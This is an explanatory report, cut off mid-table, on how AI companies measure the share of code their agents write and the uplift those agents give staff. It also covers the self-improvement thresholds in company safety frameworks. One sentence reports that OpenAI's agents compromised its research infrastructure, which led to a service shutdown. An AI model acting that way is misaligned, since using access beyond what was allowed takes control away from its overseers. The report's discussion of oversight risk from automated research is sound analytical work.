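# How AI Companies Compare Their Internal Agents with Their Own Research Staff

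## What the reports are and what a comparison with staff requires

The companies that build the most capable AI models now use those models to help build the next ones. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, published a good deal of data on how much of this internal work their agents do. An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, running code and using tools, with or without human direction. Some of the data are counts of what agents produce. Other data compare an agent's results with those of the company's own engineers and researchers, or estimate how much more those people get done with agents than without.

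These are easy to confuse. AI can write most of a company's code without being able to replace the programmers, or even making them faster. The reason lies in how code gets written and accepted.

### From a task to merged code

Software at these companies is kept in a shared codebase, a large body of files that many people change at once. Work on it starts with a task, such as a bug report or an experiment that needs new code. The engineer who takes the task makes a separate copy of the files, edits them, and runs automated tests to see whether anything broke. She then opens a pull request (PR), a proposed set of changes to the codebase. A colleague reads it, asks for corrections and eventually approves it. The changes then enter the shared codebase and become merged code. Much code is never merged, because engineers abandon some pull requests and researchers write scripts that they run once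 and throw away.

AI entered this process in stages. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark from Anthropic's Anthropic Institute, describes the stages at that company. From 2023, staff asked chatbots for short code snippets and copied the output into their text editors. In 2025, coding agents began to write and edit code on their own, sometimes whole files. Current agents also run the code and can pass hours of work to other agents. In one example, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag behind the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that the job would normally take two to three days of work.

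Agents also review code. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. When the company ran the tool on past changes, it found that these reviews would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. People still review code, but Anthropic reports that they have become a bottleneck because there is now so much more of it to read. One agent may write a change and another check it before a person approves it, and a count of merged code is the same whether that person studied the change for an hour or glanced at it.

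### How research differs from engineering

Writing code is only part of building a model. Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. Somebody has to decide whether the idea is worth scarce computing time, and then design a fair test by choosing which models to train, what to hold constant and what result would count as an improvement. Somebody then has to write the code, train the models, find out why any runs crashed, and judge whether the result is real.

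*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides this work between research scientists and research engineers. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and allocate computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep them running, fix bugs and assemble datasets. The two jobs overlap in practice. The report came out of a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, with people from AI companies, government and academia.

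Anthropic makes a similar distinction by seniority. A junior employee gets a task, such as fixing a broken export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. The company says Claude can now find its own method for a loosely specified engineering problem and can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but is still well behind them at choosing goals.

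*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divides the work much more finely. It lists over sixty tasks under six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. The group rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. It calls the ratings subjective and the list a first attempt. It made the list because it worried that forecasters extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure.

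That worry applies quite strongly to internal figures. Programs can count pull requests, but a good decision to drop a line of research may leave no record at all. OpenAI concedes in *Research acceleration* (2026), its most detailed account of agents in its research organization, that its data on the amount of code are easy to gather but hard to interpret, because nobody is sure how the amount of code relates to research progress.

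### Who publishes the figures, and where

The figures appear in several kinds of document. Some of the evidence on staff productivity is in system cards, which companies publish with their models to report capabilities, risks and safety tests. Anthropic, for instance, described the method of a staff survey in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. Companies also write reports under their safety frameworks, the policies that set out which capabilities would be dangerous and how the company would respond. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for public Risk Reports, with some redactions, that cover what the models can do and how well the company has contained the dangers.

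Most of the striking numbers appear in company essays. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic committed to publishing detailed information on how AI tools had sped up its work. OpenAI says it published its own essay because the public needs to know how AI is driving research inside the companies, and it argues that companies should have to track this publicly. Two weeks later, OpenAI called for coordinated evaluation and reporting in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. These reasons may well be sincere, but the same companies sell the coding agents whose usefulness the essays describe, and they choose which numbers to publish.

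Other reports are remarks by executives and engineers. One Anthropic employee quoted in the essay said they had not written any code in about five months. Such remarks give some idea of what the work now feels like, but Anthropic picked the essay's quotations from internal discussions and labels them individual views.

Despite their faults, documents like these contain information that public tests lack. Toner and colleagues point out that benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) give detailed, repeatable measurements but don't reflect real working conditions, whereas information from inside a company does. They would like to see more information on how often people review or correct an agent's work, how spending divides between staff and computing, whether companies stop hiring junior engineers, and how long a company keeps its best model to itself.

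### Why automated research counts as a danger

Toner and her colleagues give two reasons for concern. As agents take over more of the research, people understand less of it and are less likely to notice if a model has goals nobody intended. And if research speeds up, everyone from the company's staff to legislators has less time to react to each new capability. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. In its full form, this needs no human involvement. The workshop's participants disagreed widely about how likely that is, though most accepted that it is possible and worth preparing for.

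OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each written a version of this concern into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. High requires stronger security. At Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so the wording may change.

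Models can also cross Anthropic's threshold in two ways. The first is to be able to fully substitute for all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for AI progress to double in pace, with the automation of research plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means making two years of ordinary progress in one. If an ordinary year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale (three times the computing power, used three times as efficiently), a year at double the pace brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is different, since it need not double the pace of progress.

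Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats advanced ability in machine-learning research as something that could weaken society's capacity to manage AI risks of every kind. It also explains that Google's own record of how much AI speeds up its research can help it judge how close a model is to the threshold, because Google doesn't expect any outsider to try harder than it does to speed up machine-learning research. With most other dangerous capabilities, a company has to allow for outsiders who try harder than its own testers to draw the capability out.

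When a company measures its agents' work, it also gathers evidence on whether its own safety rules should take effect, and outsiders mostly can't check that evidence themselves. Toner and her colleagues described public knowledge in January 2026 as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from the companies. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post from May 2026, complains that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no external evaluator. Access has widened a little since then. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would work on its premises. Their stated subjects are alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and don't include checking how much faster the staff work.

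### Three claims that can come apart

People who quote these figures often confuse three claims. The first, about authorship, is that an agent produced the work. The second, about ability, is that an agent can do what a staff member does. The third is about uplift, which is how much more a person gets done with AI than without it. Each can be true while the other two are false. Suppose an engineer, Marta, finishes three tasks a week without AI.

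Suppose an agent writes nine in ten of Marta's merged lines of code. She works out the design, divides it into small pieces, describes each piece exactly and sends back whatever comes out wrong. The agent can't do her job, because it fails when she gives it a whole task and leaves it to work alone. It also hasn't made her faster. She still finishes three tasks a week, because she now spends the hours she used to spend typing on describing and checking.

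Suppose the company takes twenty tasks that Marta finished last year and gives them to an agent in a test environment, and the agent completes all twenty to the standard she met. On those tasks, the agent can do what she does. But for security reasons, the company bars agents from the system Marta works on, so she writes all the code herself, at her usual pace.

Or suppose she writes all her own code but has an agent explain unfamiliar files and search error logs, which used to take her two days of every five. She now finishes five tasks a week instead of three, an uplift of about 1.7 times, although the agent has written none of her merged code and fails almost every task it tries alone.

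The three in that last figure is its weak spot, because nobody observed the week Marta would have had without the agent. Every uplift figure depends on an estimate of this counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the AI tools. Her weeks from a year ago are a poor substitute, since she may now know the codebase better, have easier tasks, or have taken on jobs she would never have bothered with by hand. Anthropic reports an example of this last kind. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors, and the engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years. But the company presents this as work that would not otherwise have been done, so the four years are not time saved. To try to avoid this problem, the staff survey in the Opus 4.7 system card covered only the kinds of projects staff would have worked on regardless.

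A claim about an agent's ability needs a human result on the same or a similar task for comparison. It also needs to state how much help the agent had. On Epoch AI's scale, an agent that does large chunks of a task under close direction rates a 3, and one that completes most of it from a high-level request rates a 4, even though either could write 90% of the code. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern". The company's description limits the claim to work done under human direction on clearly specified problems, some of which would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days.

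OpenAI's High threshold concerns how much AI helps its researchers compared with a 2024 baseline. OpenAI's threshold of a superhuman research scientist and Anthropic's threshold of a full substitute for its research staff concern what AI is able to do. The companies' other thresholds concern the overall pace of AI progress, which may not increase at the same rate as the speed of the staff. None of these thresholds concerns who wrote the code, so a company's code share, the fraction of its code that it attributes to AI, can't show on its own whether any of them has been crossed.

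### Four questions to ask of every figure

A reader can resolve much of the confusion by asking what the company counted, what baseline it used, who graded the result, and whose work it included.

A figure can change considerably depending on what a company counts. Anthropic's leaders have said publicly that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, while the essay gives a figure of more than 80%. The two figures are compatible because the leaders' estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the essay's covers only lines merged to production.

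Baselines are another problem. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median agent use in the company's research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. But the median researcher was still using agents only modestly at the start of 2026, and growth from a small base quickly produces large multiples. The figure also measures text generated, which could rise a lot without a matching rise in finished research. Uplift figures are hard to compare because their baselines differ. OpenAI's High threshold starts from researchers in 2024, who already had chatbots, whereas Anthropic asked its staff to compare themselves with having no AI models at all, so a twofold uplift does not mean the same thing on both scales.

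Counting lines of code is easy because it needs no grader, but the count doesn't measure the code's quality. Measuring a success rate requires a grader. Anthropic grades its coding sessions with a model judge, an AI model that grades the work of people or other models. Both the judge and the model it grades are Claude. OpenAI also uses an automated classifier, and it excludes sessions whose outcome the classifier could not determine. In staff surveys, employees grade themselves, and Anthropic thinks its respondents guessed somewhat high.

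Job titles are a bad guide to whose work a figure covers. OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so a median across that group may not describe anyone who chooses experiments. It matters just as much which people an agent is compared with. Outperforming a new hire who doesn't know a codebase is much easier than outperforming the engineer who wrote it.

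## The share of internal code written by AI

The share of code written by AI depends on which code a company attributes to AI (the numerator) and which code it includes in the total (the denominator). Companies largely choose both, and can change the share by tens of percentage points without changing how their engineers work.

### How a line gets attributed to AI

Finished code doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote it, so a company has to match the code against records of what its AI tools produced. Anthropic sells software that does this for businesses using Claude Code, its coding agent, and describes the steps in the product's documentation.

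When a pull request merges, the software extracts the lines it adds. It skips blank lines, lines with only a bracket or two, and files that ordinary, non-AI programs generate, such as lock files, which list the exact versions of other software that a project depends on. It then finds the Claude Code sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and two days after it, and compares their output with the added lines, ignoring differences in spacing, quotation marks and capital letters. Lines that match count as AI-assisted. If a developer has since changed the code by more than 20%, the software no longer attributes it to Claude.

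The rules are sensible, but they measure who typed the code rather than who devised it. If Claude devises a fix and an engineer retypes it in her own style, changing a third of it, the fix counts as hers, whereas a fix she devises and dictates to Claude counts as Claude's. The software also counts only added lines, so a day an engineer spends deleting 2,000 redundant lines doesn't affect the share.

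Anthropic calls these metrics deliberately conservative, which seems fair for the count of lines. But the same dashboard shows the percentage of pull requests that involve Claude Code, which includes any pull request with at least one line from Claude. If each of ten 100-line pull requests contains one line from Claude, its share is 1% by lines and 100% by pull requests.

Some tools count code earlier, when a developer accepts it in the editor. Much of that code may never reach the shared codebase. In an example from Swarmia's *Claude Code activity breakdown*, a guide to one such set of metrics, an engineer accepts 200 lines from Claude Code while making a 10-line pull request.

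### One month of code, four shares

Suppose a company merges 10,000 lines of code in a month. Agents wrote 6,000 of them, some as small edits and some as whole new files. Another 1,500 came from autocomplete, which suggests the next few words or lines while a programmer types. Ordinary programs generated 1,500 more, and engineers typed the remaining 1,000.

| What counts as AI | Machine-generated lines in the total? | Calculation | Share |
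|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Yes | 6,000 ÷ 10,000 | 60% |
| Agents | No | 6,000 ÷ 8,500 | 71% |
| Agents and autocomplete | Yes | 7,500 ÷ 10,000 | 75% |
| Agents and autocomplete | No | 7,500 ÷ 8,500 | 88% |

A company could defend any of these. It could even claim 90% because people typed only 1,000 lines, although that would count the output of ordinary generators as AI. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that perhaps 20% or 30% of the code in the company's repositories was "written by software", according to ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development*. His phrase leaves room for the same confusion, because software was writing code long before language models existed.

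Counting code that never merges can raise the share further. Suppose the agents also wrote 5,000 lines of scripts that researchers ran once and threw away. Including those lines would raise the 60% to 73% (11,000 of 15,000) and the 88% to 93% (12,500 of 13,500).

Large files also count heavily. An agent that writes a 900-line file of routine tests adds as much to the numerator as it would by making ninety careful ten-line repairs.

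### Google's changing denominator

Google's engineers have published their formulas, so readers can see how much the denominator matters. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, June 2024) reported that AI autocomplete was completing 50% of code characters. This is the number of AI characters that engineers accepted divided by the sum of those characters and the ones engineers typed, excluding pasted text.

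Four months later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that "more than a quarter of all new code at Google is generated by AI" and that engineers then review and accept it, according to Computer Weekly. AI's role at Google is unlikely to have halved over the summer, so the two figures probably measure different things.

A later paper offers a likely explanation. Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, give two versions of the share for the same four weeks of March 2025. With pasted text in the denominator, AI wrote 28.7% of characters. Without it, the share was 70.6%. Those two results imply that of every 100 characters that entered the code, about 29 came from AI suggestions, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting. (The engineers had already excluded pastes of whole files and of 1,000 characters or more.)

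In April 2025 Pichai put Google's share at around 30%, according to *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026). That is close to the figure that includes pasted text and far from the one that excludes it. The early public figures therefore probably came from a formula that counted pasted text, though this is an inference from the numbers. Under such a formula, the AI share goes down when an engineer asks a chatbot for a function in a separate window and pastes in the answer.

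The public figure then rose quickly, from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google describes the latest figure as new code that AI generated and engineers approved. Roo Code's *Over Half of Google's Production Code Is Now AI-Generated* (2026) quotes a fuller description of the 50% from Google's Paige Bailey, who described it as code that engineers check in during a week, that passes review, and that nobody later rolls back. This is a stricter test than whether an engineer accepts a suggestion in an editor, and it measures something different. Much of the rise from 25% to 75% is surely real, since coding agents arrived in between, but some of it could come from a change in what Google counts. Google doesn't seem to have updated the figure since April, as EconoTimes' *Google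 Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* was still reporting 75% on 21 October 2026.

AI's share of code can also rise without the AI getting better at programming. Tabachnyk's team changed how Google's editor stored and reused autocomplete suggestions, so that they arrived faster and more of them appeared in time to be useful. Engineers saw more suggestions and accepted a larger proportion of them, which raised AI's share of the code by 41% relative to its earlier level.

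### What Anthropic and OpenAI have claimed

Anthropic's most careful figure, from its essay, is that AI wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out as a research preview in February 2025.

This figure is lower than the leaders' 90% or more partly because it leaves out scripts and experimental code. Anthropic gives two other reasons in a footnote. The system that attributes lines to Claude misses some of Claude's work, and the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include auto-generated code and other material that no person wrote by hand. People therefore typed only part of the other 20%.

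Anthropic doesn't give a size for either effect, but even a modest amount of generated code would matter. If one merged line in ten came from an ordinary, non-AI generator, 81% of all merged lines would equal 90% of the lines that a person or an AI wrote. The Claude Code dashboard that Anthropic's customers use leaves generated files out of the total, whereas the company's own figure includes at least some of them, so a customer whose dashboard shows 80% may be relying on Claude rather less than Anthropic does.

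Earlier statements used looser wording. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics*, from around January 2026, reported that 70–90% of the company's code was written "with Claude Code assistance". That wording could include a function that an engineer wrote and Claude edited only to tidy the variable names, though few people would call Claude its author.

That same month, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote on X that Claude had written 100% of Cherny's code for over two months, and "pretty much 100%" of the rest of the company's code. In *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, Nolan (2026) also reported a statement from an Anthropic spokesperson, made the same week, that put the company-wide figure at 70% to 90%, up to 30 points below Cherny's. The spokesperson put the figure for Claude Code's own codebase at about 90%.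 In May, when the company was measuring a little over 80% of merged lines, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said "90%-plus" on a podcast, as TechSpot reported. The measured figure deserves the most weight because it is the only one with a stated denominator.

Cherny's claim about personal work is easier to accept, since people generally know whether they write their own code. Cherny reported shipping 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. By June, Claude had been writing all of Cherny's code for about eight months, according to Fortune (2026), and Cherny said Claude Code itself was written entirely by Claude Code. But Cherny runs the team that makes the tool and is therefore a very atypical user. At OpenAI, a researcher who posts under the pseudonym roon also answered "100%" when someone asked how much of their coding AI does. Both are enthusiastic experts,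 so their experience doesn't show how much code AI writes for their thousands of colleagues.

OpenAI has no company-wide figure comparable to Anthropic's. The closest is a remark by its president, Greg Brockman, at a Sequoia Capital event in spring 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) presented it as a statement about OpenAI's own code. But JBizNews' *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says AI Went From Writing 20% To 80% Of Code* quotes him as describing a jump from 20% to 80% of "your code" during December 2025, meaning the code of developers who use such tools. In another interview, Brockman used the same two numbers for the share of typical engineering tasks that models could do.

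A share of tasks differs from a share of lines, and neither measures OpenAI's codebase. The Next Web also noted that the 80% might mean that AI wrote four-fifths of the lines, or only that it played some part in four-fifths of the work. Brockman's comment that "it's hard to know what percent is not" fits the second meaning better, and it suggests that he was estimating rather than citing a measured figure.

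Many other companies have also reported figures. TechSpot's list includes Airbnb at 60%, Snap at more than 65% and the financial company Chime, which reported a rise from 29% to 84% in four months. Some of these are shares of new code, and others are shares of shipped code or of code that AI assisted with, so they are not a useful way to rank the companies.

### The forecast of 90 percent

The best-known claim about the share of code written by AI began as a prediction. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he expected that within three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that within twelve it might be writing essentially all of it. People often drop the "might", and they tend to forget that he also said programmers would still need to specify the overall application and its design.

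Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. If the forecast was about the whole software industry, it was badly wrong. The Information checked in September 2025 by asking Claude, which gave the prediction an F and estimated that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but better evidence supports the same conclusion. Nolan cites a study published in *Science* in January 2026, which examined Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that AI had written about 29% of those from the United States and a smaller share elsewhere. EconoTimes reported that 1,149 technology professionals surveyed by the software company Sonar estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted with 42% of their code in 2025.

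Amodei defended the forecast by pointing to Anthropic. In September 2025 he said that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude". The following month, he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it held "on many teams", but not uniformly. News articles mostly reported the first statement.

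Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputes even the narrower claim. Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, estimated that AI was then writing about 50% of Anthropic's merged lines. It accepted that some teams had reached 90%, but believed they were a minority. If the count included all code that was at all useful, such as one-off scripts, Redwood thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

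If AI wrote half of a company's merged lines and all of its throwaway scripts, AI's share of all the code would be 75% with one line of script for every merged line, and 90% with four. Either ratio is possible at a company whose researchers run experiments all day, so two people could honestly report 50% and 90% for the same company if one counted only merged code and the other included scripts.

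Redwood mainly objects that listeners couldn't tell which number they were getting. It argues that people normally take the share of code to mean code that colleagues will use or that the company will deploy. It also points out that Amodei had reason to favour the higher number, which would vindicate the prediction and make AI progress look faster. But Redwood's own estimate of 50% relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, which readers can't check either. Redwood asked Anthropic to publish the number in an official document and explain what it covered. The essay largely meets that request by giving a figure of more than 80% of merged lines, with a footnote.

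The essay's figure of "more than 80%" is from May 2026, fourteen months after Amodei predicted 90% within three to six months. It still doesn't establish that AI wrote 90% of merged code, though removing machine-generated lines might raise the share to that level. Redwood had guessed that a reasonable version of the prediction would come true nine to fifteen months after Amodei made it, and that looks about right for Anthropic. Amodei's timeline was therefore too short by a factor of two or more, and "absolutely true" did not accurately describe Anthropic in October 2025. Still, the share rose from low single digits to more than 80% in about fifteen months, and a forecaster who had expected no such rise would have been further off.

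### What a high share leaves open

The share of code written by AI does not measure how much of the difficult work AI did. An engineer might spend three days finding out why a training run keeps losing accuracy, decide on a fix and ask an agent to write it, which takes 40 lines. On another team, someone might forward a vague complaint to an agent, which investigates, finds the cause and writes 40 lines that an engineer approves after a quick look. AI wrote 100% of the code in both cases, but a person did nearly all the difficult work in the first and almost none in the second.

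The companies' descriptions of human involvement don't settle which case is more common. Google's engineers approve the AI-written code counted in its 75% figure. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman says agentic coding tools went from writing 20% to 80%* (2026), Brockman said that OpenAI makes sure a human is responsible for all merged code. A person can be responsible for a change without having designed it or even read it closely. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has separately counted the pull requests that agents made autonomously, and their share is far below the share of code that AI writes.

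Amodei has been fairly clear that a high share needn't make engineers redundant. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* quotes him as saying that if Claude writes 90% of the code, "you need just as many software engineers", and perhaps more, because each can accomplish more.

If AI writes 90% of the code, it doesn't follow that engineers are ten times as productive. Redwood guesses that the gain at that share would be less than twofold, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code with very little value. A commenter on Redwood's post objected that engineers at a good company are still responsible for the quality of what they merge, so the gain should be at least fourfold unless standards had collapsed. The objection has some force, and Anthropic's staff seem to think that Claude's code is now about as good as their own. But good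 code can still be unimportant. For example, an engineer might merge a well-made web page for viewing experiment results that she would never have built by hand and could easily do without.

METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, lists this among several reasons why a line of new code may be worth less than a line of old code. AI might speed up low-stakes work more than twentyfold while producing code worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. AI might also use more than twice as many lines to do the same thing. METR presents these as possibilities that Anthropic's internal data could partly confirm or rule out. They also affect how to interpret the eightfold rise in code per engineer that Anthropic reports. In the month of 10,000 lines, if agents used exactly twice as many lines as necessary, their 6,000 lines would do the work of 3,000, and their share of the useful total would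 fall from 60% to 43% (3,000 of 7,000).

Google's engineers treat the code share as a "proxy" for productivity and measure productivity separately. Tabachnyk and colleagues studied a tool that edits code on request. They compared about 36,000 developers who adopted it during 2024 with 18,000 who didn't, adjusting for differences such as role, seniority and earlier output. Adopters submitted 17.5% more changes per month, but there was no significant difference in the time they spent actively coding on each change, adjusted for its size. The researchers concede that the exact size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose whether to adopt the tool. The tool was also much simpler than today's agents, so the 17.5% figure doesn't indicate how agents affect productivity now.

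Redwood still thinks the share of merged lines is worth tracking, because it is easier to measure than speed and has some predictive value. That value shrinks as the share approaches 100%. Cherny's personal share was 100% in both January and June 2026. Anthropic had started using several stronger models in between, but his share was already at its maximum and could not reflect any difference they made.

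## Counts of activity: code per engineer, agent hours and experiments

AI's share of a company's code can't rise above 100%, but the amount of code can keep growing, and so can the hours that agents run and the number of experiments that staff launch. Between them, Anthropic and OpenAI publish counts of all three, whoever did the work. Agents make it very easy to produce more activity, so these counts can rise sharply without the company getting much more done.

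### Lines merged per engineer

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer.

The introduction to the same essay uses a different baseline, saying that engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did "from 2021-2025". The two versions can't both be exact, because output was already rising in 2025. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day from 2021 to 2024 and 200 a day in 2025. Eight times the 2024 level is 800 lines, but eight times the five-year average is 960. The 2024 baseline is probably right, since it appears beside the chart and has a stated unit. The essay also leaves unclear whether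 the figure is a mean or a median. It refers to engineers "on average" in one place and to the "typical engineer" in the other, and a few people who merge enormous amounts of code would raise a mean much more than a median.

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, though it thinks the rise indicates an acceleration. It says it doesn't reward people for lines of code, which removes one motive for padding, but code can get longer without deliberate padding. If agents use twice as many lines as a person would for the same function, which METR considers possible, the eightfold rise shrinks to fourfold. If half of the remaining work is work nobody would have done by hand, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup, the engineer is getting through twice as much of her old kind of work. Both fractions are illustrative, and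 Anthropic hasn't published the real ones.

The extra work can still be valuable. For example, Claude's 800 fixes in April cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand.

The eightfold figure also looks odd next to Claude's share of the code. If Claude wrote 80% of merged lines, the other 20% would be 1.6 times (8 × 0.2) everything an engineer merged in 2024, when Claude wrote almost no merged code. Engineers are surely not writing 60% more code by hand than they did then, so much of the remainder is presumably output from ordinary code generators or Claude's code that the attribution system missed.

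Code output has also risen outside Anthropic. Anthropic notes that GitHub received about one billion commits (saved bundles of changes) in all of 2025, and 275 million a week by mid-2026. That pace would give roughly 14 billion in a year, but the world's output of useful software has probably not grown fourteenfold.

### What an agent-workday measures

OpenAI compares its agents' running time with its staff's working time. It reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the human total. Fortune (2026) called the post containing these figures an "unusually granular picture" of automation inside a leading company, and noted that it had no named author.

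OpenAI gets the figure by adding up the hours that agents run, dividing by eight to convert them to standard workdays, and comparing the result with the workdays of its staff. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, calculates that this equals 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human day. A single agent running around the clock for each researcher would account for 24 of those hours.

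Agents that run at the same time each add to the total. Jungco reports that OpenAI also counts the subagents they launch. If a researcher's request goes to an agent that launches three subagents, and all four run for two hours, that one request adds a full agent-workday.

An hour of agent running time does not correspond to a fixed amount of human work. Claude's search for the debugging flag that crashed Anthropic's training jobs took a quarter of an agent-workday but replaced two to three days of human work. An agent that spends eight hours pursuing a wrong explanation still adds a full agent-workday to the count, though it produces nothing useful. Technical improvements can even lower the count. If OpenAI made its agents twice as fast, the same work would take half as many agent-workdays.

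Counts of agent hours also depend on whether they include the time an agent spends waiting for a test or training run to finish. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a paper about use of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes runtime as the amount of active agent work on a user's behalf. OpenAI doesn't specify whether its research figure leaves out waiting time.

The 3.1 figure is a ratio of totals, so a small number of very heavy users can raise it a lot. In June, OpenAI found that staff at the 99th percentile of use regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, or at least 7.5 agent-workdays. Most researchers are therefore probably below 3.1. The phrase "agent-workdays of effort", which OpenAI repeated in an essay for business readers that September, can suggest that every researcher has gained three extra colleagues, but the company hasn't shown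 that 3.1 times the hours produces 3.1 times as much research.

### Spending per researcher

AI use varies widely among OpenAI's researchers. By mid-August, according to OpenAI, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference (the running of trained models) per day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI calculates these amounts at the API prices that outside developers pay, not at its own costs. The amounts also don't show that anyone thought the results were worth the money, because, as Johnston and colleagues explain, OpenAI's staff have no limits on how much AI they use, and extra use costs them little.

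The median also depends on OpenAI's broad definition of a researcher. If infrastructure engineers adopted agents first, the median could rise steeply while the people who design experiments changed their habits much less. OpenAI's records also miss some use because its internal tools change so quickly, which could make the median too low.

Willison (2026) described OpenAI's chart as showing a median near zero in February, about $50 a day in April and $150 in June, then a steep climb to around $600 that began in late July. His best guess was that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the increase could reflect a higher price per token (the small chunks of text that models read and write) rather than more work.

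The timing of the rise in agent spending weakens the case for using it as a measure of research. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training. Computing for reinforcement learning, in which models learn from trial and error, fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows under tighter restrictions. Agent spending rose fastest while OpenAI was restricting this important kind of research, and some of that spending may have paid for the rebuilding.

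### Experiments and requests for help

The number of experiments is a closer measure of research than lines of code or agent hours. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Use of Codex grew over the same period, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew considerably.

This is a serious confounder, because if a company doubles the number of chips per researcher, each researcher can run twice as many experiments of the same size without any help from agents. To separate the two causes, OpenAI could compare teams whose computing budgets stayed the same but whose use of agents changed. It would also have to account for the size of experiments, since twenty quick trials may use less computing power than one large run and teach the researcher less.

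The average can also understate what agents contribute. Suppose ten people run ten experiments each, and agents then enable five colleagues who had run none to run one each. The total rises from 100 to 105, but the average per active experimenter falls from ten to seven.

OpenAI's researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that gets those questions instead. Attendance also fell at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

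This evidence is modest but more persuasive than a large token count, because each question a researcher no longer needs to ask saves time for two people. Agents may not be the only cause, since the team that dropped its office hours turned to improving its systems, and better systems also produce fewer questions. Fewer questions may mean less contact among staff. An employee quoted by Anthropic said that small favours between colleagues used to create "a little mutual awareness", and that Claude is faster but each request to it is a lost chance to work with someone.

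### Which parts of research the agents do

To find out what its researchers were using agents for, OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens with the taxonomy of AI research that Epoch AI published in June. The six phases cover the following work:

| Phase | Work it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue and where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
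| Build | Code and datasets |
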